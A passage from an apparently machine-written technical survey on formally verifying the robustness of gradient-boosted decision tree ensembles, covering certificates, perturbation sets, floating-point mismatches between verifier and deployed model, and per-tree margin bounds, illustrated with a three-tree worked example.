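# Formal verification of robustness for gradient-boosted decision trees: certificates, Lipschitz bounds and their limits

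## Boosted trees, small input changes and what a certificate claims

Gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDT) are machine-learning models that predict by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. They are usually used on tabular data, with one row per patient, loan applicant or computer file and one column per measured feature. Like other learned classifiers, a GBDT can change its prediction when an input changes very slightly. In formal verification of robustness, a verifier takes a trained model, an input and a set of permitted changes, and tries to prove that no permitted change alters the prediction. Whenever a permitted change does alter it, some verifiers also produce an example.

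*TabTune* (2025) calls boosted trees, in libraries such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the de facto standard for tabular prediction in research and production. Newer models have caught up. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran untuned models on 1,815 datasets. The best boosted-tree model came first on 31.6% of them, the best conventional neural network on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a pretrained model that needs no training on the new table, on 34.5%. Trees still did best on tables with skewed features, and Jiang and colleagues recommend them as a fast first check before anything more complex. In *Seldon TFM family*, the Neuralk-AI Research Team (2026), which offers pretrained models of this kind itself, reports that they now lead public leaderboards, ahead of tuned tree ensembles.

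In some of these uses, someone has a reason to change the input. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, trained a LightGBM malware detector on 2.6 million files, with 500 boosting rounds and 64 leaves per tree. It caught 94.48% of malicious test files at a false-positive rate of 1%. They also collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had flagged at first. On those, the area under the precision-recall curve for a detector with the same settings fell from 0.997 to 0.57. Nobody wrote these files to defeat that particular model, so the drop measures something looser than robustness in the sense used below, but it shows what motivated opponents produce. A fraudster who can adjust the amount or hour of a payment is in a similar position, as is an applicant facing a credit model. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) cites a study that built credit-risk models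 for financial institutions with XGBoost. In medicine, the change is more likely to be a measurement error. The same mathematics applies, because a worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on whether the change is deliberate.

### From an input to a score

A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the convention that an input goes left if the feature is at most the threshold and right otherwise. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the number that the tree outputs.

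The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box with sides parallel to the axes, called the *leaf box*. At the root, the region is the whole input space, and each test on the path then narrows one feature's interval. Going left lowers the interval's upper end to the threshold, and going right raises its lower end to the threshold. The leaf box is the set of inputs within the final interval for every feature. Every input in it gets the leaf's value, however close it is to the edge.

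Boosting builds a sum of such trees one at a time. As Aragón Mladosich and Croux (2026), in *Robust XGBoosting for Regression*, set it out, the procedure starts from a constant guess, fits a small tree that reduces the loss of the current predictions, multiplies the tree's output by a shrinkage factor (0.3 by default in XGBoost), adds it, and repeats. For a problem with two classes, −1 and +1, the result is a score

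F(x) = f1(x) + f2(x) + … + fT(x),

whose sign gives the class. If y is the true class, then yF(x) is the *margin*, positive when the model is right.

Training uses this margin to weight examples. Under the exponential loss used in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019), each example has weight exp(−yF(x)) when the next tree is fitted, so an example with margin 1.2 has weight 0.30 and one with margin −0.5 has weight 1.65. In ordinary boosting, this weight does not depend on how close the example lies to a threshold.

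Each tree is constant on its leaf boxes, so the sum is constant wherever the input stays in the same leaf of every tree. This region is the intersection of one leaf box from each tree, so it is also a box. When the input crosses a threshold and leaves the box, it enters a different leaf in at least one tree, and the score can jump.

### Three trees, two features

The following model is small enough to check by hand. It has two features, x1 and x2, and its leaf values already include any shrinkage.

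- Tree 1 gives −0.6 if x1 ≤ 0.45, else +0.5.
- Tree 2 gives +0.4 if x1 ≤ 0.55, else −0.7.
- Tree 3 gives −0.3 if x2 ≤ 0.40, else +0.3.

A positive score means class +1. Three trees with two leaves each allow eight combinations of leaves, but two are empty because no input has both x1 ≤ 0.45 and x1 > 0.55, so six regions remain. The last column gives the distance from the input x = (0.50, 0.50) to each region, measured by the larger of the two feature changes.

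| x1 | x2 | Trees 1 + 2 + 3 | Score | Class | Distance from x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ≤ 0.45 | ≤ 0.40 | −0.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.10 |
| ≤ 0.45 | > 0.40 | −0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 | 0.1 | +1 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | ≤ 0.40 | 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.6 | +1 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | > 0.40 | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 | 1.2 | +1 | 0 |
| > 0.55 | ≤ 0.40 | 0.5 − 0.7 − 0.3 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.10 |
| > 0.55 | > 0.40 | 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.3 | 0.1 | +1 | 0.05 |

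The score at x is 1.2. Only two regions belong to class −1, and reaching either requires lowering x2 to 0.40, a change of 0.10. Reaching the left one also requires lowering x1 to 0.45, a change of 0.05. The distance used here is the larger of the two changes, so the nearest differently classified input is 0.10 away, for instance at (0.45, 0.40).

The *robust radius* r* is the distance from x to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. The margin predicts r* poorly. At (0.30, 0.90), the score is only 0.1, but x2 has to fall to 0.40 for the input to leave class +1, so r* is 0.50. This input's margin is a twelfth of the margin at (0.50, 0.50), yet its robust radius is five times as large.

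The class of an input exactly on a threshold can depend on whether the tests use "at most" or "less than". The point (0.45, 0.40) belongs to class −1 because the tests here use "at most". With "less than", the class would not change at distance 0.10, but it would change at distances arbitrarily close above 0.10. Andriushchenko and Hein send an input on the threshold to the right, while Chen and colleagues send it to the left.

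### What a certificate is about

A guarantee covers a set of changed inputs, called the *perturbation set*, which is usually every point within some distance ε of x. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) used four distances and described the kind of change each one favours. For the step from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.45, 0.40), the four distances are as follows.

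- ℓ∞ is the largest single feature change, here 0.10. It favours small changes spread over many features.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the changes, here 0.15. It favours changes to few features and also limits their size.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change, here about 0.112. It favours small changes that are less concentrated.
- ℓ0 is the number of features changed, here 2. It puts no limit on how far each feature moves.

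In this model, changing only one feature cannot flip the prediction at (0.50, 0.50), however large the change. The score drops to 0.1 if only x1 changes and to 0.6 if only x2 changes.

A *certificate* is a proof that the prediction is constant on the perturbation set. A certificate for radius ε is therefore a lower bound on r*. An *attack* is a search for a changed input that flips the prediction, and when it succeeds, the distance to the input it found is an upper bound on r*. (Some authors use "certificate" for the radius instead of the proof. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, do so.)

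A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a point that some permitted change can flip. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always decides whether such a change exists, so a refusal to certify means that one does. When an incomplete verifier refuses, the input may be fragile or the bound may be too loose, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out. Complete verification of tree ensembles takes a lot of computation. Kantchelian and colleagues proved in 2016 that the underlying problem is NP-complete, and *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, growing exponentially with model size.

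A certificate also doesn't establish that the prediction is correct. If the true class of (0.50, 0.50) were −1, the model would be wrong there, but a proof that its prediction stays the same throughout a radius of 0.09 would still be valid. Brau and colleagues stress this point, and it is why the usual summary figure is *certified accuracy* at radius ε, the share of test points that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at ε.

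In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues measured r* in practice by computing the nearest evading inputs for several kinds of model trained on handwritten digits, including logistic regression, a support vector machine and a three-layer neural network. Boosted trees and random forests were consistently the most brittle, although their accuracy was competitive. Trees need not be this brittle, since a boosted model trained on millions of evading inputs became the most robust in their comparison. In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees whose provable robustness on image benchmarks was competitive with that of convolutional networks trained for provable guarantees.

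### Why the three accuracies come in a fixed order

Fix a test set, a distance and a radius ε, and consider three groups of test points, all of which the model classifies correctly.

- C contains the points that the verifier certifies at ε.
- R contains the points that no input within ε can flip.
- A contains the points for which the attack finds no flipping input within ε.

Every point in C is also in R, because a sound verifier certifies nothing that can be flipped. Every point in R is also in A, because an attack succeeds only by exhibiting a flipping input within ε, and the points in R have none. Counting the points and dividing by the size of the test set gives

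certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Both gaps can occur at a single point. Suppose the true robustness radius at (0.50, 0.50) is 0.10. An incomplete verifier proves a radius of only 0.05, and the closest adversarial example an attack finds is (0.40, 0.38), at a distance of 0.12. At ε = 0.08 the point is robust but does not count towards certified accuracy. At ε = 0.11 an adversarial example exists, but the attack does not find one within that distance, so the point still counts towards accuracy under attack.

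The two outer figures are therefore not equally reliable. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) explains that, for neural networks, accuracy under attack holds only against the attacks that somebody tried, whereas certified accuracy on the test points holds against any change within the radius, including those of attacks not yet invented. If the two figures are close, they give a tight estimate of the true robust accuracy. If they are far apart, either the verifier is loose or the attack is weak, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK* that an attack that always finds a flipping input when one exists is itself a complete verifier.

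The inequality holds only if all three figures refer to the same model, test points, distance and ε, a condition that is easy to break when comparing results across papers. Some verifiers are probabilistic and may certify a fragile point with a small stated probability, in which case the left-hand inequality holds only up to that probability. Terms also vary. "Verified accuracy" in Chen and colleagues and "certified robust accuracy" in Brau and colleagues both refer to proved results. Andriushchenko and Hein report errors instead of accuracies, which reverses the inequalities, so their certificates give an upper bound on the robust test error and attacks give a lower bound.

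### The other kind of robust boosting

Statisticians have long used "robust boosting" in a different sense, for resistance to outliers or wrong labels in the training data. Aragón Mladosich and Croux give a current example for regression. In one simulation, they corrupted 5% of the training rows and measured the error on clean test data. The error of standard XGBoost rose from 1.27 to 1.96 when they shifted only the values to be predicted, and to 2.58 when they also shifted the features. The error of a variant with a different loss function stayed between 1.28 and 1.29 throughout.

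All of that happens before there is a model to verify. Bad training data changes which trees are learned, whereas a certificate applies to fixed trees and covers only changes to the input. A model that learned from wrong labels can therefore have large certified radii around wrong predictions. Resistance to outliers in the training data also does not guarantee anything about r*.

Retraining also voids old certificates. Suppose retraining on data with a few corrupted rows moved the threshold of tree 3 from 0.40 to 0.47. The score at (0.50, 0.50) would still be 1.2, but the prediction would flip at (0.45, 0.47), so r* would drop from 0.10 to 0.05. A certificate of radius 0.09 proved for the old trees would be false for the new ones.

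### Why neural-network verifiers do not carry over directly

Most work on robustness verification concerns neural networks, but part of it transfers to trees. Li and colleagues pose verification as a minimisation problem, in which one finds the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set and certifies robustness if it is positive. This formulation fits trees equally well. The obstacle to reusing the neural-network tools is how they carry out the minimisation.

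A typical network alternates linear maps with the function max(0, z), known as ReLU, which has a kink at zero but no jump. Many fast verifiers compute an interval that must contain z and, if the interval includes zero, replace the kink with a triangle of permitted values. For z between −0.001 and 0.001, the triangle is at most 0.0005 high, so the verifier loses little precision when the perturbation is small. By contrast, if x1 in the three-tree model ranges from 0.449 to 0.451, tree 1 outputs either −0.6 or +0.5. A similar convex relaxation must also include every value in between, although the tree never produces them, and shrinking the interval around 0.45 does not narrow this range.

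Gradients also fail to show whether small input changes matter. The score is flat inside each box, so its gradient at (0.50, 0.50) is zero. The zero gradient gives an attacker no direction to search in, but attacks that need only the model's outputs still work, as Chen and colleagues noted in 2019. Some certificates divide the margin by a Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast the score can change. These certificates assume a continuous score, but here the score jumps by 1.1 at x1 = 0.45 over an arbitrarily short distance.

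The score of a boosted tree model takes only finitely many values on the perturbation set, even though the set contains infinitely many points. There is one value for each combination of leaves that some permitted input can reach. Chen and colleagues use this fact in their verifier. A combination is possible exactly when its leaf boxes and the perturbation set share a point, which can be checked for an ℓ∞ perturbation set by comparing intervals feature by feature. The three-tree model requires checking at most eight combinations, but a malware detector with 500 trees of 64 leaves each has about 10^903 in total. Most of these are empty or out of reach of a small perturbation, but a verifier has to rule them out without listing them.

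## Choosing the changes to certify against, and checking that the verified model is the deployed one

A verifier works on the perturbation set its user supplies, so someone must first express concerns such as noisy blood tests, padded malware files or embellished loan applications as numerical limits on how the inputs can change. The verifier also works on its own copy of the model. If that copy differs from the deployed code, a correct proof about the copy may not hold for the deployed model.

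### What ε means in years and dollars

Suppose the two features of the three-tree model are a loan applicant's age and yearly income. In the training data, age runs from 18 to 90 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and income runs from $0 to $200,000 with a standard deviation of $25,000. Min-max scaling maps each feature's range onto 0 to 1, so a change of ε in the scaled feature is a change of ε times the range in the original units. Standardization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so a change of ε in the standardized feature is a change of ε times the standard deviation in the original units.

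| Feature | ε = 0.05, min-max scaled | ε = 0.05, standardized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.05 × 72 = 3.6 years | 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 years |
| Income | 0.05 × 200,000 = $10,000 | 0.05 × 25,000 = $1,250 |

Chen and colleagues used min-max scaling to make radii comparable across datasets. The comparison is rough because each feature's unit depends only on its smallest and largest values in the data. A single applicant with an income of $1,000,000 would raise the $10,000 in the table to $50,000.

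Rescaling a feature together with its thresholds leaves every path through a tree unchanged, so for a given set of trees the scaling affects only the meaning of ε. The thresholds of the three-tree model are on the min-max scale, where the input (0.50, 0.50) is a 54-year-old who earns $100,000. The nearest applicant in the other class is 3.6 years younger and earns $20,000 less. On the min-max scale these changes measure 0.05 and 0.10, so r* is 0.10. After standardization they measure 0.24 and 0.80, so r* is 0.80. Readers therefore need to know the scaling to interpret either radius.

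A more direct approach is to set a tolerance for each feature in its own units, say half a year for age and $5,000 for income, and divide each feature by its tolerance. Then ε = 1 means that both features stay within their tolerances.

### Fitting the box to the concern

Each feature can have its own tolerance, which can be larger in one direction than the other, and the resulting intervals always form a box. For measurement error, the instrument's data sheet gives the interval around each reading. If the error is 2% of the reading, the interval widens as the reading grows. A malware author can pad a file more easily than shrink it, so the interval for file size extends far above the original value but only slightly below it. A date of birth that the lender checks against a passport gets an interval of zero width.

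Verifying such a box takes no more work than verifying an ℓ∞ ball that reaches the same leaves. The 2019 method of Chen and colleagues uses the perturbation set only at the start, to discard every leaf whose box does not overlap it. This interval comparison is the same whether the limits are x − ε and x + ε or any other two numbers. The later steps rely on the fact that boxes of any proportions all share a point if every two of them overlap. A larger box can take longer to verify because it keeps more leaves.

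One-sided limits can change whether a prediction can be certified. Suppose the $100,000 is a documented minimum, so the true income may be higher but not lower, and the age may be anything from 18 to 90. The box then runs from 0 to 1 in x1 and from 0.50 to 1 in x2. Every score in it is either 0.1 or 1.2, so the prediction is constant across the box, although the symmetric radius is only 0.10.

Categorical features need separate treatment. Many pipelines use one-hot encoding, which turns a category such as employment status into one 0/1 column per possible value. If the trees split such a column at 0.5, a change of 0.05 never crosses the threshold, so a certificate for ε = 0.05 covers no change of category. Letting every column range from 0 to 1 makes the box too large, because it then includes rows with several employment statuses at once and rows with none. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation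 of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes AURORA, an attack-based testing tool that treats both kinds of row as invalid. For a proof, one can fix the columns at each permitted category in turn and verify one box per category. Faster algorithms for categorical changes are covered with the ℓ1 and ℓ2 certificates.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and lists further constraints, including that some features take only whole numbers. Ignoring this constraint doesn't invalidate a proof, because a certificate for all real-valued ages between 52 and 56 also holds for the whole ones. But it makes a refusal to certify less informative. In the example, the input that flips the decision has an age of 50.4, but if the form accepts only whole years, an applicant would have to go down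 to 50.

By the same reasoning, certificates stay valid under any enlargement of the set, but some refusals become false alarms. Leaving out a change that somebody can really make is worse, because the certificate then doesn't cover it. AURORA discounts implausible changes gradually. It gives an attack result full weight up to a distance computed from the medians of the numerical features and the number of categorical ones, then lowers the weight to a tenth at twice that distance. Gradual weighting may suit an average score, but a certificate needs a definite boundary.

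### Budgets and linked features

A box allows an attacker to make all the permitted changes at once. In practice, someone who lies on one line of a form may have less time or money left to falsify the next. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes an attacker by a budget and a list of rewriting rules. Each rule has a feature, a range of values in which it applies, an interval of amounts that the attacker may add, and a cost. The attacker can apply rules repeatedly and in any order until the budget runs out.

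One of their rules for credit-card customers raises the credit limit by 20,000 New Taiwan dollars if it is below 200,000, at a cost of 10. Three full steps raise a limit from 150,000 to 210,000, where the rule no longer applies. This uses half of their largest budget for this dataset, 60, and leaves the rest for other changes. For census data, adding up to four weekly working hours has a cost of 100 and adding up to $2,000 of capital gains has a cost of 50, so a budget of 120 allows either change but not both.

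The inputs such an attacker can reach form several separate boxes. The smallest box around them all also includes inputs with both the extra hours and the extra capital gains, which the attacker can't reach, so a certificate for it is valid but a failure to certify may be a false alarm. Calzavara and colleagues avoided this by cutting each rule's interval at the model's thresholds and trying one input per piece, since all inputs in a piece get the same prediction. On a wine dataset, half the largest budget was enough to make ordinary boosted trees and random forests almost random classifiers. However, the researchers estimated the costs themselves, and different costs would put different inputs within reach.

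Linked features cause a different problem. In one of Dyrmishi and colleagues' examples, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt. A box that lets all three vary separately includes rows in which the sum is wrong. The valid rows lie on a slanted plane through the box, so pairwise overlap between leaf boxes no longer guarantees a common valid point. For example, if two features must add up to 1, a leaf box with x1 > 0.5 overlaps one with x2 > 0.5, and each contains valid points, but no valid point lies in both because its features would add up to more than 1.

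In the three-tree model, suppose x1 and x2 are shares that must add up to 1, and x1 can only fall from 0.50. Then x2 can only rise, and the prediction never changes. A verifier that lets x2 fall independently would report (0.45, 0.40) as a counterexample, even though those shares add up to only 0.85.

General-purpose solvers can accept the missing equation as an extra constraint. For example, *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) checks physical rules on models of earthquake-induced ground movement by writing the trees as formulas in linear real arithmetic. Such a formula can express a total directly, but not a ratio, because a ratio involves division. If a loan lies between $95,000 and $105,000 and the income between $47,500 and $52,500, the ratio lies between 1.81 and 2.21. One can use those limits as a box, though it will include some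 impossible combinations. Alternatively, one can rewrite each test in terms of the original figures. For positive incomes, "loan divided by income is at most 2" means the same as "loan is at most twice the income", which is linear. The leaf regions are then no longer boxes in those figures, so the fast interval comparison no longer works.

### Changes that ought to alter the answer

Some small changes should change the prediction. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a lender may be right to refuse a loan when an applicant goes from employed to unemployed, even though only one feature has changed. Any rule with a cut-off also separates some applicants who are almost identical.

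In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such cases from real defects. They ran the verifier of Chen and colleagues on a robustly trained boosted model for ijcnn1, a benchmark dataset, with ε = 0.004 around 2,200 random test points. It found 258 violations. They then looked at the labels of training points within ε of each test point.

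- In 35 cases, two nearby training points had different labels, so a change of class was to be expected.
- In 137 cases, all the nearby training points had the same label, so the data gave no reason for a change.
- In 86 cases, there was no pair of training points nearby to compare.

The data supported a change of class in 14% of the violations, contradicted it in 53% and left a third undecided. This comparison assumes that the training labels contain no outliers. The shares vary a lot between datasets. At the same ε, the data supported the change in 349 of 352 violations for an ordinary model trained on diabetes data, but in none of 461 for a robustly trained web-spam model. The diabetes figure is doubtful because it would require hundreds of cases in which two training patients with different labels both match a test point to within 0.4% of the range on all eight features.

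The number of violations is a poor measure of the number of defects, because some cut-offs may be deliberate. Where one is, the user can end the box at the cut-off or review the violations there separately. Chandra and colleagues instead search over all inputs for "glitches", where the prediction changes and then changes back as one feature increases.

### The same trees in different code

Even with the right perturbation set, a proof covers the deployed model only if the verifier evaluates splits the same way. At each split, XGBoost sends an input left if the feature is strictly less than the threshold, while LightGBM does so if it is less than or equal. The libraries' model dumps show which operator each uses. Chen and colleagues apply their "at most" convention to XGBoost models. The class can differ only for inputs exactly on a threshold, such as (0.45, 0.40) in the three-tree model,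 but these can be common when a feature has few distinct values. One can test for the mismatch by running the verifier and the deployed model on every threshold value and the nearest representable numbers on either side, then comparing the leaves they reach. Replacing each threshold in a strict test with the next lower representable number fixes the mismatch, because a value is less than the old threshold exactly when it is at most the new one.

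Differences in numerical precision cause a similar mismatch. According to *TreeWalker* (2026), which presents a program for running tree ensembles quickly, XGBoost models use 32-bit numbers and LightGBM models use 64-bit ones. In 32 bits, a threshold of 0.45 is stored as about 0.44999999. If each test sends inputs left when they are at most the threshold, a program that compares a 64-bit input of 0.45 with the stored threshold sends it right, and (0.45, 0.40) scores 0.6 instead of −0.5.

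Rounding to 32-bit floating point is tiny for ages and incomes but not for large numbers. Current timestamps in seconds since 1970 are above 1.7 billion, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 128 seconds apart. A certificate for shifts of up to 30 seconds, proved in exact arithmetic, may therefore be false for the deployed model. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) address this in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* by requiring the verifier and the deployed code to share the same precision and prediction function. Their verifier, VoTE, uses 32-bit numbers, as scikit-learn and CatBoost do.

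After the comparisons, the model adds up its leaf values, and in floating-point arithmetic the result can depend on the order of addition. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an extreme example in which 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, computed from left to right in 64 bits and rounding downwards, is 0 instead of 1. TreeWalker reorders trees by default. With reordering off, it matched a reference library bit for bit on 30.2 million rows scored by LightGBM models. For XGBoost models, it adds the 32-bit leaf values in 64-bit arithmetic, and its sums were closer to the exact ones than XGBoost's own on all 117,096 rows compared. A more accurate sum can still change the predicted class if the score is very close to zero.

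A safety margin on the score solves this for trees. The rounding error of a sum of T numbers, added in any order, is at most about (T − 1) × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 6 × 10^−8 for 32-bit arithmetic. With 500 trees and leaf values whose absolute values are at most 0.1, that is 0.0015. If the verifier proves that the margin stays above 0.0015 rather than just above zero, the certificate holds for every order of summation. In the three-tree model, the bound is about 2 × 10^−7, far below the smallest score of 0.1.

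The same approach covers rounded or converted leaf values. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* reports an experiment with leaf values rounded to three decimals. This rounding moves each leaf by up to 0.0005, so across 500 trees the score can move by up to 0.25, which is no longer negligible. *InTreeger* (2025) converts tree models to integer arithmetic and compares them with 32-bit versions on a held-out quarter of the data. All predictions agreed, and for a forest of 100 trees the probabilities differed by around 10^−8. Agreement on ordinary test rows is weaker evidence than the error bound, because the worst cases a verifier finds are often much closer to a tie.

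### Rounding attacks on certificates

Rounding errors have already invalidated published certificates for other models. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched neighbouring floating-point numbers just inside the certified radius for inputs that change the prediction. They found such inputs in more than half of cases for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear model of handwritten digits and up to 15% for a neural network. These rates apply when the distance is also computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. With a guaranteed upper bound on the distance, the rates were lower but still above zero. Subtracting a small constant from the radius did not restore the guarantee, and some attacks succeeded even after a reduction of 0.1. The paper instead proposes interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed lower and upper bounds through every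 operation.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier with false smoothing certificates and proposes a sound procedure. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) finds counterexamples even to certificates that include some slack. It explains that such counterexamples are rare in practice because rounding errors are very small in naturally trained 32-bit networks and most test images pass the check by a wide margin. The risk is greater if an adversary controls the weights.

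None of these attacks targets an ordinary tree ensemble, and an attack on one would have to work differently. A network multiplies and adds its inputs, so its rounding errors vary with the input and accumulate from layer to layer, and they have to be bounded at every layer. A tree ensemble only compares inputs with thresholds and adds stored constants, so it is enough to match the comparisons exactly and allow a margin for rounding error in the sum. A smoothed tree ensemble loses this advantage because smoothing adds floating-point noise to the input.

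### Blank fields, decision thresholds and preprocessing

Larger mismatches can arise in the steps before and after the trees are evaluated. XGBoost learns a default branch for missing values at each split, and checking intervals of numbers does not cover blank fields. Suppose tree 1 sends blanks left and tree 2 sends them right. An applicant with x2 = 0.50 and no recorded age then scores −0.6 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −1.0 and falls into class −1. No numerical age could produce this result, because no number reaches both leaves. If applicants can leave a field blank, the verifier has to check the default branches as a separate case. XGBoost also treats an absent entry in a sparse table as missing, but a zero in a dense table as the number zero. Scoring the same rows in both formats reveals the difference.

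The final decision may also use a threshold other than zero. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), which counts the decisions that change when a model runs at another precision or on other hardware, sets an approval threshold of 0.8130 for one of its mortgage models. If a boosted model's score is the logarithm of the odds, a probability of 0.8130 is a score of 1.47. A certificate that the score stays positive would not cover the approval decision, and the three-tree model, whose highest score is 1.2, would approve nobody. Subtracting 1.47 from the score before verification fixes this. The study's procedure is also a useful test of the whole system. It freezes the threshold first, then scores the same records in every environment and counts the decisions that differ.

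A change in preprocessing can invalidate a certificate even if the trees stay the same. Suppose the bank recomputes its min-max scaling after adding a customer with an income of $250,000. An income of $100,000 now becomes 0.40 instead of 0.50. The 54-year-old's score falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and r* falls from 0.10 to 0.05 because lowering x1 to 0.45 is now enough to flip the decision. Expressing the thresholds in dollars and years before verification prevents this problem. The proof still doesn't cover imputation, clipping or category encoding unless the verified function includes them.

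The verifier's counterexamples are good tests of the complete pipeline. A tester can convert each one back into a raw record and send it through the production system. If the prediction does not change, the verified and deployed models differ somewhere. Certified points do not provide this check, because two programs can agree on the class while following different paths through the trees. For certified points, the tester can compare the leaf that each record reaches in every tree.

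## Fast certificates: bounding trees one by one and in groups

Given a perturbation set and a faithful copy of the model, a verifier has to find the lowest margin in the set. For a single tree, it can do this exactly in time proportional to the tree's size. For a sum of trees, finding the exact answer can take exponential time, so fast verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin and certify the prediction if that bound is positive.

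### Checking every leaf of one tree

In 2019, Chen and colleagues gave a simple procedure that finds r* for one tree.

1. Build every leaf box.
2. For each leaf and each feature, measure the gap between the input and the leaf's interval. The gap is zero if the input's value lies inside the interval, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer end. The largest gap is the ℓ∞ distance from the input to the leaf.
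3. Among the leaves that predict another class, take the smallest distance.

Merging the three-tree model into a single tree gives an example. The merged tree tests x1 ≤ 0.45, then x1 ≤ 0.55 if the first test fails, and finally x2 ≤ 0.40 on every branch. Its six leaves are the six regions listed earlier, with the summed scores as leaf values. The two leaves with negative scores are both 0.10 from (0.50, 0.50), so r* is 0.10.

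For a tree with n nodes and d features, measuring every gap takes on the order of nd steps. Chen and colleagues reduced this to n by updating the distance on the way down. Each test moves one end of one interval inwards, so only that feature's gap can change, and it can only grow. The distance to the child's box is therefore the larger of the parent's distance and the new gap. In the merged tree, going left at the root gives a distance of 0.05. Going left again at x2 ≤ 0.40 gives a gap of 0.10, which becomes the new distance. The program visits each node once and does a fixed amount of work there. (Anyone copying the published pseudocode should start the running minimum at infinity. The paper prints 0, which would make the answer 0 for every input.)

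To check a single radius, the verifier only needs to determine whether any leaf of another class lies within that radius of the input, without computing the exact distance. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes this version, which also takes on the order of nd steps and works for any ℓp distance. The verifier annotates the nodes once per model and reuses the annotations for every input.

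Merging all the trees first would make this procedure exact for any ensemble. But the merged tree needs a leaf for every non-empty combination of the original leaves, so merging is practical only for very small models.

### Adding up the worst leaves

Andriushchenko and Hein avoided the merging in 2019 by treating each tree separately. For a perturbation set S around x, their bound is

min over x′ in S of yF(x′) ≥ Σt min over x′ in S of y·ft(x′).

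The bound holds because each tree contributes at least its own minimum at any permitted input x′. The margin at x′ is therefore at least the sum of the minima, even for the worst permitted input. The two sides are equal exactly when a single permitted input gives every tree its minimum.

Each term on the right involves only one tree, and the verifier computes it by taking the lowest value of y·ft among the leaves that S can reach. The total work is proportional to the number of leaves in the ensemble.

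For the three-tree model at (0.50, 0.50), where y = +1, the bound behaves as follows.

| ε | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum of minima | True minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.08 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −1.6 | −0.5 |

At ε = 0.08, x1 ranges from 0.42 to 0.58. Tree 1 has its worst leaf at x1 ≤ 0.45 and tree 2 at x1 > 0.55. Some inputs in this range reach each leaf, but none reaches both. The bound still includes both leaf values and equals −1.0, although the score never falls below 0.1. The largest radius it certifies is 0.05, half the true radius of 0.10. The certificate holds at exactly 0.05 because x1 = 0.55 still goes left in tree 2.

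Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used the same kind of sum in 2019 to bound a model's output over its whole input domain. Their tool computes the sum first and examines combinations of leaves only when the sum fails to prove the property. This order is sensible for robustness too, since the sum is quick to compute and is enough to certify the easy points.

How far the bound overstates the error depends on the model. Andriushchenko and Hein compared the bound with the exact robust error, the share of test points that the model gets wrong or that some permitted change can flip. They computed the exact error with an integer program. For ordinary boosted trees of depth 4 on eight two-class datasets, the bound was too high by 0.1 to 10.4 percentage points. The largest gap was for a model that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s, at ε = 0.3. The exact robust error was 89.6%, but the bound gave 100%,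 so it certified none of the 10.4% of points that were both correctly classified and robust.

The gap is sometimes wider for deeper trees. On cod-rna, a dataset of RNA sequences, it was 2.2 points at depth 2, 5.5 at depth 4 and 12.3 at depth 8. (The paper's main table gives a smaller exact error at depth 4, 37.6% instead of 41.6%, but its detailed table lists 37.6% as the result of an attack.) For a model that distinguishes 1s from 5s, the gap shrank from 10.5 points at depth 2 to 1.9 at depth 8. The deeper models also had fewer trees on both datasets, so these figures don't isolate the effect of depth.

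When Andriushchenko and Hein trained the trees to do well on this bound, the gap was at most 0.5 percentage points on the same eight datasets at depth 4. The gap was larger for their ten-class models. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the bound gave 15.8% and the integer program gave 12.5%, but the integer program took 5.5 days for the full test set, compared with 4.6 seconds for the bound.

### One-split trees can be grouped by feature

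Trees 1 and 2 conflict because both test x1. If every tree is a decision stump (a tree with only one split), as in the three-tree model, a verifier can remove all such conflicts by adding up the trees that use the same feature before finding the minimum.

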